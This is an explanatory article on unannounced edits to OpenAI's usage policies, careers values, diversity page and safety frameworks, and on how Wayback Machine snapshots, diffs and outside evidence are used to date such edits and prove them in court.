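# Silent edits to OpenAI's policies and web pages, and how outsiders detected them

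## What counts as a silent edit

OpenAI publishes its customer rules, statements of principle and safety documents on its website. It can rewrite these pages at any time, and a visitor normally sees only the latest wording. Since 2023, journalists, researchers and former employees have repeatedly compared old copies with current ones and found changes that the company had not pointed out.

One of the best-known silent edits dates from 10 January 2024, when OpenAI rewrote its usage policies, the rules on what customers may and may not do with its services. The old version banned "military and warfare" uses by name, and the new one did not include that phrase. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* reported the removal the same week. The list of changes at the foot of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still has an entry for that date, but it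 describes the rewrite only as an update "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance" and doesn't mention the ban.

A silent edit is a change to a published page that the publisher either does not announce or announces without saying what changed in substance. The January 2024 rewrite is the second kind. The definition does not depend on motive, because the page looks the same whether the company hoped nobody would notice or a web editor fixed a heading and didn't think to announce it.

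### Live pages, snapshots and diffs

The live page is the version a visitor sees now. A snapshot is an earlier copy stored by an archive with the time of capture. Most known cases rely on snapshots from the Wayback Machine, the public collection of the Internet Archive, a non-profit library. A diff compares two versions and marks the text that was added, removed or altered. The programmer Simon Willison, for instance, turned the mission statements from OpenAI's tax filings into successive versions of one text, with a revisions page that shows every edit since the first filing.

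A changelog is the publisher's own dated list of changes. The one under OpenAI's usage policies has fourteen entries going back to February 2021. The publisher chooses what to write in each entry, so an entry may not match the diff, which is computed directly from the old and new texts.

An article in OpenAI's help centre is a small example. On 18 November 2026, *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026) listed four changes to the rules that "take effect on November 20, 2026." By 5 December the article was titled *November 2026 Usage Policies update* and said the changes "took effect" on 20 November. The title, the tenses and a few linking phrases differ between the two copies, but the four listed changes are the same. The only trace of the edit on the later page is the line "Updated: 22 hours ago." This technically meets the definition of a silent edit, though nobody has any reason to object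 to it.

### What depends on each page

How much an edit matters depends on the kind of page. Some pages are part of a contract, others state what the company intends or has done, and others promote the company.

The usage policies are part of OpenAI's contracts, though a reader could easily miss this because the index page, *Terms & policies*, lists them under "Policies" rather than "Legal," with the description "Ensuring our technology is used for good." The *Terms of Use* (2026), which individual users accept, require them to comply with the usage policies and let the company close an account for a breach. For business customers, the May 2025 version of the services agreement (a newer one took effect in January 2026) made the usage policies, the service-specific terms, and the policy on sharing and publication part of the contract by reference.

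The Charter, OpenAI's 2018 statement of the principles it follows in pursuing its mission, is not on that list. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone, and the company defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The text is undated and repeatedly uses the phrase "we commit to." In it, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

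The company's main safety framework also states commitments. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the Preparedness Framework as its process for tracking AI capabilities that could bring new risks of severe harm, and the document covers the safeguards those capabilities call for. A system card, the report OpenAI publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards, mostly records facts rather than commitments. Editing one can change the public account of what the company had tested by release.

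OpenAI's careers page and its launch posts, which announce products or deals, are publicity, but they are useful as evidence of what the company wants customers and recruits to believe. A launch post can also quote binding text. OpenAI's February 2026 post announcing an agreement with the US Department of War quoted clauses of the contract. The contract still binds both parties if the post is changed or removed, but the post may be the only place outsiders can read those clauses.

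### Five kinds of change

Most changes can be classified by asking whether the page dates the change, whether a changelog or announcement mentions it, whether that entry describes what changed in substance, and whether the publisher still offers the old version. The table gives the usual answers for five kinds of change.

| Kind of change | Date given? | Logged? | Substance described? | Old version still offered? |
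|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlogged edit | No | No | No | No |
| Logged but undescribed edit | Yes | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Page removed or redirected | No | No | No | No |
| New document beside an old one | Yes, for the new document | As a publication, not as a change | Seldom | Yes, at its own address |
| Openly labelled update | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |

The careers page is a clear example of an unlogged edit. In autumn 2023 OpenAI replaced all six "core values" listed there, including "Thoughtful" and "Collaborative," with five new ones headed by "AGI focus." Semafor's *OpenAI quietly changed its core values* showed the change using an Internet Archive copy from 25 September, and The Independent's *ChatGPT creator quietly changes core values from 'thoughtful' to 'scrappy'* placed it between that date and 16 October. Policy papers can change the same way. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI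 updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025) reported that in January 2025 OpenAI dropped a line about models being "politically unbiased by default" from its economic blueprint, a set of proposals for the US AI industry.

OpenAI's removal of its ban on military use is the standard example of an edit that was logged but not described. Such an edit can be harder to catch than an unlogged one, because readers who see the log entry may assume they know what changed.

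A redirect sends visitors to another page without the error message that a removed page produces. By February 2025, the old address of OpenAI's page on its commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion led to a page about "building dynamic teams" that did not contain the word "diversity." People of Color in Tech, which credited the news site TechCrunch with the discovery in *OpenAI Removes Diversity Commitment Page From Its Website* (2025), could not establish when OpenAI had made the change.

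Readers often mistake a new document for an edit of an old one. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published five principles for the company's work, and Euronews (2026) compared them with the Charter as the 2018 and 2026 "versions" of one text. OpenAI had not altered the Charter, which was still online in June 2026, though the comparison is a fair way to study how the company's language has changed. OpenAI did not make clear which document prevails where they differ, and outsiders cannot settle that with a diff. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) also promised that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change," which gives outsiders a standard for judging later edits.

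OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains an openly labelled update. The post opens with a block headed "Update on March 2, 2026," which quotes the new contract language on domestic surveillance, and the February announcement follows. The label covers only the change it describes, so a reader would still need a snapshot from before 2 March to be sure that nobody had also changed the older text.

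OpenAI has made the last of the four questions easier to answer for some of its legal pages. The terms of use and the usage policies now link to a previous version, and OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) remain online, labeled as an archived page. OpenAI could remove these copies at any time.

Some cases fall between the kinds. In April 2025 OpenAI announced a new version of the Preparedness Framework in a dated post, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a change log as its first appendix. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, nevertheless wrote that it was "quietly reducing its safety commitments," because the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose). Fortune (2025) reported that other specialists praised the same update for its clearer risk categories. Even if Adler is right that the commitment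 shrank, whether the change counts as silent depends on whether the post or the log mentioned the dropped tests. Headlines about OpenAI often use "quietly" for anything from an unrecorded deletion to an announcement that leaves something out.

### Who relies on the old wording

Customers have the most direct interest in past versions, because the policies that bind them can depend on the date. Under the May 2025 services agreement, a business was subject to the policies in force on the date of the agreement, its most recent order form or its last renewal, whichever was latest. So a firm that signed an order form with OpenAI in June 2025 generally stayed under the January 2025 usage policies until it renewed, even though OpenAI rewrote them in October 2025. Updates required by law and newly launched services were exceptions. To know its obligations, such a firm needs the text as it stood in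 June. The data company Databricks keeps a printout of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) in its product documentation.

US federal agencies have a firmer version of the same arrangement. In an enterprise agreement for federal buyers, OpenAI fixed the policies "as in effect as of the Effective Date" and agreed that later material updates would not apply unless the customer accepted them or the law required them. If the documents conflict, the policies take precedence over the order form and the agreement itself, so a web page's wording on the effective date can override the rest of the contract.

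Individual users have less protection. OpenAI promises them thirty days' notice of changes to the terms of use that materially harm them, but other changes apply as soon as the company posts them. OpenAI doesn't mention the usage policies in this promise, though it offers a form people can fill in to hear about updates to them.

Staff and applicants rely on what OpenAI says it expects of them. In its 2023 values, the company told them that anything that did not help with AGI was "out of scope." Someone who had joined a few months earlier because "Thoughtful" was a listed value might reasonably want to know when the values changed.

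Regulators have begun to need these pages too. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The framework includes a section on how the company updates and approves it. Once a law refers to a company's published framework, an unexplained edit to that framework may become a legal matter.

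Historians can use old pages to check later accounts. In March 2025 Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy lead, accused OpenAI of "rewriting history" in a new company post that touched on the 2019 launch of GPT-2, an early language model (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). The dispute was about how OpenAI had approached the launch and involved no edit to an old page. But much of the evidence is what OpenAI published in 2019, which is good evidence only if the original wording survives.

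### Why most edits are harmless

Websites often change for trivial reasons. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that stores dated versions of company policies and compares them automatically, checked OpenAI's usage policies between 29 June and 26 July 2026 and marked two of 34 sentences as modified, but it reported no material change and described the text before and after as identical. In May, ConductAtlas recorded that OpenAI had removed the words "Services agreement |" from the header of its business terms, which altered one sentence out of 215. In July, it recorded an edit to the web page for the Frontier Governance Framework that removed a title line and added the word "Loading...".

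A count of unannounced edits is therefore weak evidence of a company's candour, since nearly all of them could be of this sort. A better test is whether someone who had relied on the old wording would now have to act differently, or would believe something different about what the company had promised or done. The removal of the military ban passes this test, unlike the new header. A person has to read the whole diff to apply the test, because both sorts of change can be made at once. The Intercept noted that the January 2024 rewrite that removed the ban also included many other substantial changes to language and formatting.

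## How an archive captures a page and how a change is dated

How precisely outsiders can date an edit depends largely on how often the Wayback Machine happened to visit the page.

### From request to snapshot

A capture starts when a crawler, a program that visits web addresses automatically, reaches the page, or when a person enters the address in the archive's "Save Page Now" form. Crawlers make most captures. According to the Internet Archive's *The Wayback Machine's Save Page Now is new and improved* (2019), the archive was saving hundreds of millions of pages a day, tens of millions of them at users' request.

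*Save Page Now 2 Public API Docs Draft* (Vangelis Banos, 2022) describes what the service does when a user asks it to save a page. It first sends the site a quick query to check that the page is online. It then usually loads the page in a headless browser, which is a browser without a window, and runs scripts for about five seconds so that late-loading text and images can appear. It follows up to three redirects. After 50 seconds it stops browsing and checks whether it has enough content to keep. By default it saves only pages returned with status code 200, which means success. It also tries to save the page's images, style sheets and scripts, and users can ask for a screenshot.

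According to Banos's documentation, the service has two limits that can cause it to miss an edit. If the archive already has a copy less than 30 minutes old, the service returns that copy by default instead of making a new one, so a user who requests a capture just after an edit may get the old text. The service also captures any one address at most ten times a day, or once every 2.4 hours if the captures are evenly spaced.

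The archive stores the data that the site sent back in a large file with many other responses. It records the time and computes a fingerprint of the content with SHA-1, a standard formula that turns any file into a 160-bit number. Identical files have the same fingerprint, and adding a single comma changes it completely, so a researcher can tell whether two captures differ without opening either.

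Two different files could share a fingerprint. Skeptric's *Unique Key for Web Captures* estimates the chance of at least one accidental match among n files as about n²/(2m), where m is the number of possible fingerprints, 2¹⁶⁰. For a trillion files, that is roughly 3 in 10²⁵. Accidental matches are therefore too unlikely to matter when dating an edit to a careers page, although people can construct matching files on purpose.

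Finally, the archive adds a row to its index. Archive-It, the Internet Archive's subscription service for libraries and other institutions, uses an index derived from the Wayback Machine's. According to Archive-It's guide, each row lists the page's address, the time of capture, the file type, the status code, the fingerprint, the size, and the position of the response in the storage files. When someone opens a snapshot, the archive finds the row and fetches the response from that position. The page displayed can differ from what a visitor saw at the time, for instance if an image comes from another date.

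### Reading and searching the index

The address of a snapshot consists of the Wayback Machine's address, fourteen digits, and the original address of the page. The digits give the year, month, day, hour, minute and second of capture in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). One snapshot of OpenAI's careers page, *Join us in shaping the future of technology* (2023), has the digits 20230318085923, so the archive captured it on 18 March 2023 at 08:59:23.

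It's important to read these digits on the snapshot that opens, because the lookup in the Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine APIs* (2013) returns the snapshot closest to the requested date, which may be from a different day. Someone who asks for 1 October could get a page from 25 September and would then date the old wording six days too late.

A researcher can get a full list of captures by querying the index directly. *How to get a list of captures from the Wayback Machine*, by the programmer alexwlchan, includes a short Python function that does this for any address and rebuilds the link to each snapshot from its timestamp. The index is more complete than the calendar most visitors use. Archive-It's calendar, for example, shows at most one capture per hour by default.

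To find an edit, the researcher requests every capture of one exact address, adding a start and end date if the list is long. The researcher then collapses the list on the fingerprint, which removes each row whose fingerprint matches that of the row before. This leaves the first capture of each successive version. Collapsing compares only neighbouring rows, so if a company deleted a sentence and later restored the page exactly, the list would have three rows and still show the reversal.

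Collapsing keeps only the first capture by date, as Preserve Public Health Data's *Downloading from the Internet Archive* explains, but the last capture of the old version matters just as much for dating an edit. Suppose an archive captured the same text on 1, 8 and 20 March and a changed text on 24 March. The collapsed list includes only the captures from 1 and 24 March, so it places the edit somewhere in a 23-day period. The full list narrows this to the last four days. A researcher can use the collapsed list to find the first changed capture, but then has to check the row just above it in the full list.

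A page's fingerprint can also change when its wording hasn't, for example because a script or menu changed, so someone has to open the snapshots and look for the phrase in question. If a page has hundreds of versions, the quickest way is to open one in the middle of the list, check whether the phrase is there, and repeat with the half that must contain the change. Nine checks are enough for 500 captures, provided the phrase changed only once.

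### The dating interval

If the last snapshot of the old text was taken at time A and the first snapshot of the new text at time B, the change must have happened between A and B. This period is the dating interval. The snapshots don't show that any moment within it is more likely than another, so the accurate way to report the date is "between A and B". Reporting it as "on B" is a common mistake.

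If there are several sightings of each version, A is the latest sighting of the old text and B is the earliest sighting of the new. Any extra capture taken between A and B shortens the interval, whichever version it shows, but a capture outside the interval doesn't help. Frequent captures can make the interval very short, as with the hourly snapshots of September 2026.

Evidence from outside the archive can also narrow the interval. The Internet Archive tells lawyers who want certified printouts of snapshots that the best source on a page's contents is whoever posted it, followed by someone who visited it at the time. OpenAI's own changelog is the first kind of source, and its entry of 10 January 2024 dates the rewrite of the usage policies to a single day. A journalist who describes a live page is the second kind.

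News reports date the end of the interval more reliably than the start. An article that describes the new wording must have appeared after the change, so its publication time is safe to use as B. If an article describes the old wording as current, its publication time is not a safe choice for A, because the reporter may have looked at the page several days earlier and the company could have changed it in the meantime. The safe choice is the time of the reporter's visit, which articles rarely give.

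### The core values, autumn 2023

Several outlets disagree about when OpenAI replaced the core values on its careers page.

The snapshot of 18 March 2023, republished on an unrelated website, lists the old values with their descriptions. OpenAI's undated *Core values* page lists the new ones. The table follows Business 2 Community, which matched each old value with the nearest new one.

| Old value | OpenAI's description | Nearest new value | OpenAI's description |
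|---|---|---|---|
| Audacious | Make bold bets and go against established norms | AGI focus | Build safe, beneficial AGI; anything that doesn't help is out of scope |
| Thoughtful | Consider the consequences of the work; welcome diversity of thought | None | None |
| Unpretentious | Don't avoid "boring work" or try to prove you have the best ideas | Intense and scrappy | Work hard and with urgency, often on unglamorous things |
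| Impact-driven | Care about real-world implications and applications | Make something people love | Have a "transformatively positive effect" on people's lives |
| Growth-oriented | Value feedback and continuous learning | Scale | "When in doubt, scale it up" |
| Collaborative | The biggest advances grow from work across teams | Team spirit | Teams may differ, but their overall purpose must stay aligned |

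OpenAI could have altered the March wording in the six months before the edit, but that seems unlikely to matter much. Louise Matsakis's *OpenAI has quietly changed its 'core values'* (2023), the Semafor report on the change, lists the same six names in the same order from the snapshot of 25 September. Business 2 Community quoted the phrases "bold bets" and "boring work" from the same snapshot.

The change looks smaller in the descriptions than in the headings. OpenAI dropped "Unpretentious" as a heading but told staff to "be unpretentious and do what works" under "Intense and scrappy." It also dropped "Collaborative," but "Team spirit" is about collaboration, and its description opens with the same three words as the one for "Collaborative," "Our biggest advances." The list of staff benefits is identical in the two copies.

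"Thoughtful" is the real loss, since no item in the new list is about staff considering the consequences of their work. Business 2 Community saw traces of the idea in the new commitment to "safe" AGI, but the old page already described OpenAI's work as developing "safe and beneficial AI systems," so this wording did not replace "Thoughtful."

The last reported snapshot of the old list is from 25 September 2023, so that date is A. Using The Independent's end date of 16 October as B gives an interval of 21 days. But Matsakis's article, published on 12 October at 2:59 p.m. Eastern time (18:59 UTC), described the new list as the one on the live page, so 12 October is a better B and the interval is 17 days. The Independent credited Business Insider with spotting the change first. If Business Insider published before Semafor did, its article's date would shorten the interval further.

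One outlet, the technology site Futurism, gave a different starting date. Noor Al-Sibai's *The Ever-So-Ethical OpenAI Just Replaced Its "Core Values" With Completely Different Ones* reported that OpenAI still had the old values on 21 September, according to an Internet Archive snapshot. Al-Sibai attributed this to Semafor, but Matsakis's article has 25 September, as do The Independent and Business 2 Community. The 21st is most likely a slip, although Semafor could have corrected its own date after Al-Sibai read the article. Even if a snapshot from 21 September exists, the interval doesn't change, because A is the latest sighting of the old text, which is still the 25th.

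A researcher could try to narrow the interval by searching the index for captures of the careers page between 25 September and 12 October. Without such a capture, the evidence dates the change only to late September or early October 2023.

The dates also don't show why OpenAI made the change. The company did not immediately reply to Matsakis's request for comment. The Independent asked whether the new values signalled a shift in direction, but its article contains no answer.

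### The diversity page, early 2025

Redirects are harder to date than rewrites. After OpenAI redirected the address of its page on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), that address had no new text to compare with the old. The clearest trace of a redirect in an archive's index is a change in the status code from 200 to a redirect code such as 301. A user who tries to save the old address may not notice anything unusual, because Save Page Now follows the redirect and returns the final address.

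OpenAI's old page, *What we believe*, described the company's investment in diversity, equity and inclusion as "ongoing" and supported by its leadership, and said the company was committed to improving. It also described technical work on the harmful biases that AI systems learn. The statement was at least two years old when it disappeared, since its opening paragraph was on OpenAI's careers page on 14 January 2023, under the heading "Commitment to Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" (OpenAI, 2023). The replacement page refers instead to people with "different backgrounds."

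It is fairly certain that the change happened on or before 14 February 2025, because People of Color in Tech described the redirect that day.

The evidence for the start of the interval is weaker. *Tech Companies In Trump's Stargate AI Project Back DEI Programs* (Habiba Katsha, 2025), published by the same outlet, People of Color in Tech, on 24 January, described the diversity page as still on OpenAI's website. But Katsha credited ABC News with first reporting that the page existed, and may not have visited it independently. ABC's reporters probably looked at the page because of Stargate, a data-centre venture that President Donald Trump had announced with OpenAI and other companies on 21 January. If so, they saw the page on or after that date, and the interval is at most 24 days, from 21 January to 14 February.

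Other outlets gave single dates. AIN's *OpenAI follows in the footsteps of Meta, Google, and Amazon* (2025), an article on a Ukrainian technology site that drew on TechCrunch's reporting, pointed to 27 January. That date fits the interval and could be right, but it could also be the date of a snapshot, which would mark only one end of an interval. Buildremote's *23 Major Companies That Deleted DEI Web Pages* dates the change to 17 April 2025, which is impossible because People of Color in Tech had described the redirect two months earlier. Someone at Buildremote may have noticed the change or found an article about it that day.

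The start of the interval matters more here than it did for the core values because people linked the change to Trump's new policy. AIN wrote that the policy was "forcing" OpenAI to remove the page. Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked a decades-old executive order on diversity in the same week. If the page had last been seen the previous autumn, OpenAI could have removed it before the election, and the policy might not have been the cause. Katsha's article makes such an early removal unlikely, though the evidence is second-hand.

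The timing of the removal, shortly after the inauguration, doesn't show that the policy forced OpenAI to take the page down. OpenAI could have acted on legal advice, followed other technology companies that were cutting similar programmes, or replaced the page in an already planned redesign. The company does not appear to have publicly explained the removal.

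## What an archived copy can and cannot prove

A good snapshot shows that the archive's crawler requested a particular address at a particular time and received the saved content in response. That is often enough to document a silent edit. The snapshot of OpenAI's careers page from 25 September 2023 is strong evidence that the company still listed "Thoughtful" as a core value that day, even without confirmation from OpenAI.

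An archived copy can misrepresent the live page if its parts were captured on different dates, if the way it is displayed has changed since the capture, or if the crawler received something that ordinary visitors did not. These problems can easily hide a sentence that was on the live page, but they are much less likely to add wording that the page never contained.

### Parts from different dates

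The Wayback Machine stores a page's main file, which normally holds the text, separately from its images, style sheets and scripts. It combines them when someone opens the snapshot. If it has no copy of an image from the time of the main capture, it uses the copy closest in date. The date in the snapshot's address therefore applies only to the main file.

Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel (2015), in *Evaluating the Temporal Coherence of Archived Pages*, measured how often this produces a mismatch. They found 2,756 of 4,000 sample addresses in at least one archive and used at most one capture of each per month. This gave them 82,425 successful captures of main pages, with about 20 embedded files each.

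Researchers compared each embedded file's capture time with the "last modified" date sent by the original server. Suppose the archive captured a page in May and one of its images in June. If the server had last changed the image in April, the image already existed in that form in May, and the combination is genuine. If the server changed it in late May, after the archive had captured the page, the snapshot shows a version of the image that did not yet exist at the time of that capture. One real snapshot, of a university department's home page in May 2005, included files captured between nine days and 2.1 years later.

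*Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (2015) found a provable mismatch in at least 5% of the reassembled pages. Its more alarming title refers to the finding that at most 17.9% of the pages were both complete and consistent in date, while at most 38.7% were consistent in date. The title doesn't mean that four out of five archived pages are misleading about their text, because a single missing image makes a page incomplete and many files lacked dates good enough to show whether they were consistent.

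The wording of a policy is usually in the main file, so it has a single capture time. On a page built by scripts, however, the main file is nearly empty and the browser fetches the text separately. The text may then have a different date from the one in the snapshot's address, or may be missing. In the forum thread *Make Discourse play nice with the Wayback Machine*, a user tried to save a page with Save Page Now and got a copy that read "Oops! That page doesn't exist or is private." A likely cause is a script that fails in the archive, which may also explain why ConductAtlas recorded the word "Loading..." as an edit to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework page.

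To find out when a sentence on an archived page was captured, a researcher can open the stored main file and search for it. If the sentence is there, the date in the archived copy's address applies. Otherwise, the researcher has to find the file that contains the sentence and use that file's capture time.

### Changing the display after the capture

Someone can also change how a snapshot looks without altering the archive's stored data. *Rewriting History*, a 2017 study by Lerner, Kohno and Roesner, demonstrated this on a 2011 snapshot of the Reuters home page. The page had loaded some of its content from another domain, which nobody owned by the time of the study. The researchers bought the domain and put their own material there. Anyone who then opened the snapshot saw an invented headline and different images, until the researchers switched the attack off.

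They identified three weaknesses:

- Some snapshots load content from the live web by mistake, as the Reuters page did.
- The archive serves pages from many sites under its own domain, which defeats the browser's usual barrier between sites and lets one archived page's code interfere with another's.
- If the archive never captured one of a page's files, an attacker can supply a replacement later.

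The researchers also found that a "large fraction" of archived pages had at least one of these weaknesses, though in most cases only the owner of a particular domain could exploit them.

To address the first weakness, the Internet Archive added a Content Security Policy, which tells browsers not to load material from outside the archive. It also began showing users how the capture times of a page's parts compare with the snapshot's, which makes intruding files easier to spot. *Client-side Reconstruction of Composite Mementos Using ServiceWorker* (Alam, Kelly and colleagues, 2017) describes another defence, a script that intercepts a snapshot's requests in the browser and keeps live content out.

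Despite these fixes, site owners could still tamper with snapshots of their own pages. Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025), in *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, built test websites and had eight archives each save at least 195 of the pages. They could alter a snapshot after its capture at seven of the eight, including the Wayback Machine. The Wayback Machine's security policy did not cover some of its own pages, including an error page, so a script hidden in a snapshot could open one of those pages and fetch new content through it. The snapshot could also refer to a file dated 2050. The archive looks for the capture nearest to that date, so each time the attacker saved a new version of the file to the archive, the old snapshot changed too.

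The exception was Archive.today, which removes scripts and keeps only how the finished page looks. A site could still supply it with false content at the time of capture. Kirchner and colleagues told all eight archives about the problem in April 2025. By the time their paper appeared that October, Perma.cc, an archive run by a Harvard library lab, had released patches. The Internet Archive had acknowledged the findings and was discussing fixes.

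There is no public evidence that OpenAI has tampered with archived snapshots of its pages. The known cases suggest it hasn't, since outsiders found its edits by noticing that the snapshots differed from the live pages, and a company that tampered with snapshots would presumably make them match.

### What the crawler received

Websites often send different content to different visitors, because a company may have regional versions of a page or test new wording on a fraction of its visitors. Kirchner and colleagues saw the Wayback Machine's crawlers use 19 network addresses, all in the United States, so text that a company shows only to Europeans would probably be missing from the archive's snapshots. During a test, successive captures might switch between two wordings, and the first capture of the new wording would then show only that the test had begun.

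To rule this out, a researcher can check whether the new wording appears in several captures in a row and look for a copy made from another country. In the same study, the web archives Arquivo.pt and Megalodon crawled from Portugal and Japan, respectively, and Archive.today used machines in 19 places.

A crawler may also receive an error page or a security check. In Ainsworth and colleagues' sample, 6.4% of the main-page captures failed, mostly because the site was temporarily unavailable. A failed capture doesn't show that the company had removed the page.

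OpenAI's site blocks some automated visitors. When the security service ScanMalware scanned openai.com, it received a page titled "Just a moment..." and concluded in its *Security Scan Report* that bot protection had blocked it. This doesn't show whether the site also blocks the Internet Archive, and outsiders can easily misjudge why captures are missing. In the thread *Cloudflare blocking Wayback Machine from archiving Stack Exchange questions*, users blamed bot protection for missing captures in May 2025, but a Stack Exchange staff member who had checked a week of traffic disputed this. A claim that a company removed a page is safer if several captures have the same "not found" code or redirect and a person has seen the same result in an ordinary browser.

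### Missing copies

The lack of a snapshot proves very little, because most of the web's lost pages were never saved. The Pew Research Center found that about a quarter of the pages it sampled from 2013 to 2023 were no longer accessible. According to the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), the Wayback Machine had saved roughly 15% of those dead pages. OpenAI's main policy pages are far more prominent than the average page in that sample, but an obscure help article may not be.

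Coverage can also fall suddenly. *The Wayback Machine's snapshots of news homepages plummet* (Deck and Tameez, 2025) found that captures of 100 news sites' home pages fell by 87% between May and October 2025. Gizmodo's *The Wayback Machine's Snapshotting Breakdown* quoted the underlying counts of 1.2 million captures from 1 January to 15 May and 148,628 from 17 May to 1 October, two periods of almost equal length. The A.V. Club's *The Internet Archive has been archiving way less lately* reported gaps for government websites too.

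Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, blamed the drop in captures on a breakdown in some archiving projects. He also said that some of the missing captures existed but were not yet indexed, according to Mashable's *Wayback Machine's archiving mysteriously plummets* (2025). A researcher who finds a gap should therefore search the index again some months later.

An 87% fall in captures would matter little for CNN's home page, which the archive had been capturing hundreds of times a day. For a page captured once a week, the typical period within which an edit could be dated would grow to about eight weeks. There don't appear to be any published capture counts for openai.com.

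Some publishers now block the Internet Archive because they fear that AI companies will use it to collect their articles. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* reported in April 2026 that 23 major news sites and Reddit were blocking its crawler. By June, Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* was citing a count of more than 340 local US news sites that limited its access. In the Internet Archive's *FAQ Publishers Blocking the Wayback Machine*, Deck says that many publishers acted as a precaution and that none could show that an AI company had taken their content this way.

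No public report lists OpenAI among the sites that block the Internet Archive, and a smaller archive, Kiroku (2026), was still able to copy its home page on 6 April 2026. Blocking by news publishers still affects the evidence, because news articles help to date many of OpenAI's edits and publishers can change those articles too. For example, an early snapshot of Semafor's article on the core values could show whether the article originally gave the date as 21 September. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) argues more broadly that journalists lose one way of checking public claims when archives cannot capture pages.

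Existing snapshots can also disappear. According to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Wayback Machine*, the Internet Archive has said it complies with site owners' requests to stop archiving their sites. It also used to apply a site's robots.txt file, which contains instructions for crawlers, to existing snapshots as well as new ones, so a company could make all its earlier snapshots unavailable at once by adding a block to the file. In 2025, Kirchner and colleagues found that the archives they tested either did not request the file or disregarded it, but owners can still ask directly. Saving a copy of an important snapshot elsewhere the same day guards against its removal.

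### Second archives, hashes and timestamps

The best check on a snapshot is a copy in a second archive with its own crawler and storage. If both archives captured the same sentence around the same date, a technical fault in one of them is unlikely to explain the wording. Comparing the two copies is better than merging them, because Ainsworth and colleagues found that filling gaps in one archive's pages with files from others made the pages slightly more complete but less consistent in date.

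A hash, a fingerprint that archives compute for each capture, can show whether a file has changed since someone recorded its hash. This check works only on the stored file, because archives rewrite links and scripts when they display a page and may load some images from a different capture the next time. The displayed version can therefore have a new hash even if nobody has tampered with it. *Blockchain Can Not Be Used To Verify Replayed Archived Web Pages* (Nelson, Weigle and colleagues, 2018) argues that recording hashes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, does not solve this problem.

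To create a trusted timestamp, an outside service signs a file's hash together with the current time, which proves that the file existed by then. Kiroku adds one when someone first exports a capture, so the timestamp dates the export, which may be much later than the capture.

Neither method proves that a file came from the website in question. *Difficulties in timestamping archived web pages* (2017), by the Web Science and Digital Libraries Research Group, gives the example of a private archive named "Michael's Evil Wayback." In July 2017, the archive captured a NASA page on carbon dioxide levels, and by October its copy had changed. A timestamp from July would have exposed the change. If the archive had falsified the page before anyone timestamped it, the timestamp would only have shown when the false version existed.

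### How US courts treat snapshots

A party offering a document as evidence in a US federal court must authenticate it by producing enough evidence that it is what the party claims. The standard is low, but courts generally want someone to vouch for an archived copy.

In *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), the Second Circuit upheld the use of Wayback Machine screenshots as evidence against a man convicted of computer intrusion. The screenshots showed websites registered in his name, which prosecutors linked to a scheme to generate fake clicks on advertisements. He argued that prosecutors had not authenticated the screenshots. The court disagreed because the Internet Archive's office manager had testified about how the archive captures and preserves pages, and had compared the screenshots with the archive's own records. The defence could cross-examine the manager about the archive's reliability,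 and the jury could decide how much weight to give the screenshots.

Gasperini had relied on *Novak v. Tucows*, a 2009 case in which the same court let a judge exclude such screenshots. Unlike in Gasperini's case, nobody in *Novak* had testified about where the screenshots came from. The court instead followed *United States v. Bansal*, a 2011 ruling by another appeals court. Law Journal Newsletters' *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2018) recounts that prosecutors in *Bansal* used snapshots of alleged online pharmacies and that an archive employee testified about them.

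The Fifth Circuit's *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring, Inc.* (2022) is closer to a dispute an OpenAI customer might have, because it depended on the terms a website displayed on a particular date. A company won an online auction with a bid of $177,500 and then refused to pay. It argued that the auction's terms limited its liability to 20% of the bid, or $35,500, and offered a printout and a Wayback Machine snapshot as proof. The trial judge accepted both and awarded the smaller sum.

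The appeals court reversed the judgment. The witness for the printout worked for the auction house, but another company hosted the terms, and she knew little about that company's site or records. The snapshot had no witness. The trial judge had taken judicial notice of it, which means accepting a fact without formal proof because its source is beyond reasonable question. The appeals court held that a private internet archive does not meet that standard. The ruling is compatible with *Gasperini*, where the court had a witness and did not have to treat the archive as beyond question.

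An affidavit, or sworn statement, from the Internet Archive can often take the place of a witness. Siskinds, a law firm, describes one US trial court that rejected printouts because the plaintiff had no affidavit and another that accepted printouts submitted with one. LexisNexis (2019) gives the price of an affidavit as $250, plus $20 or $30 for each address and $100 for a notary. The Internet Archive has described such requests as "a significant drain" on its time and funds, and the State Bar of Michigan has published advice that lawyers should first try to avoid involving the Archive's staff.

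Unless OpenAI agreed on the text, a business that had to prove which usage policies applied to it in June 2025 would probably find an affidavit worth the cost. The printout that Databricks keeps might not be enough. The Fifth Circuit noted that a witness is unlikely to have the necessary direct knowledge of online content that a third party created and maintained.

### What no snapshot shows

Even a perfect pair of snapshots shows only that the text changed between two dates, not who changed it. The edit history of OpenAI's publishing system might show that, although it may name only the web editor who pasted in the new text. To find out who approved the wording, outsiders would need internal messages or testimony, which they could get from former employees or through a lawsuit.

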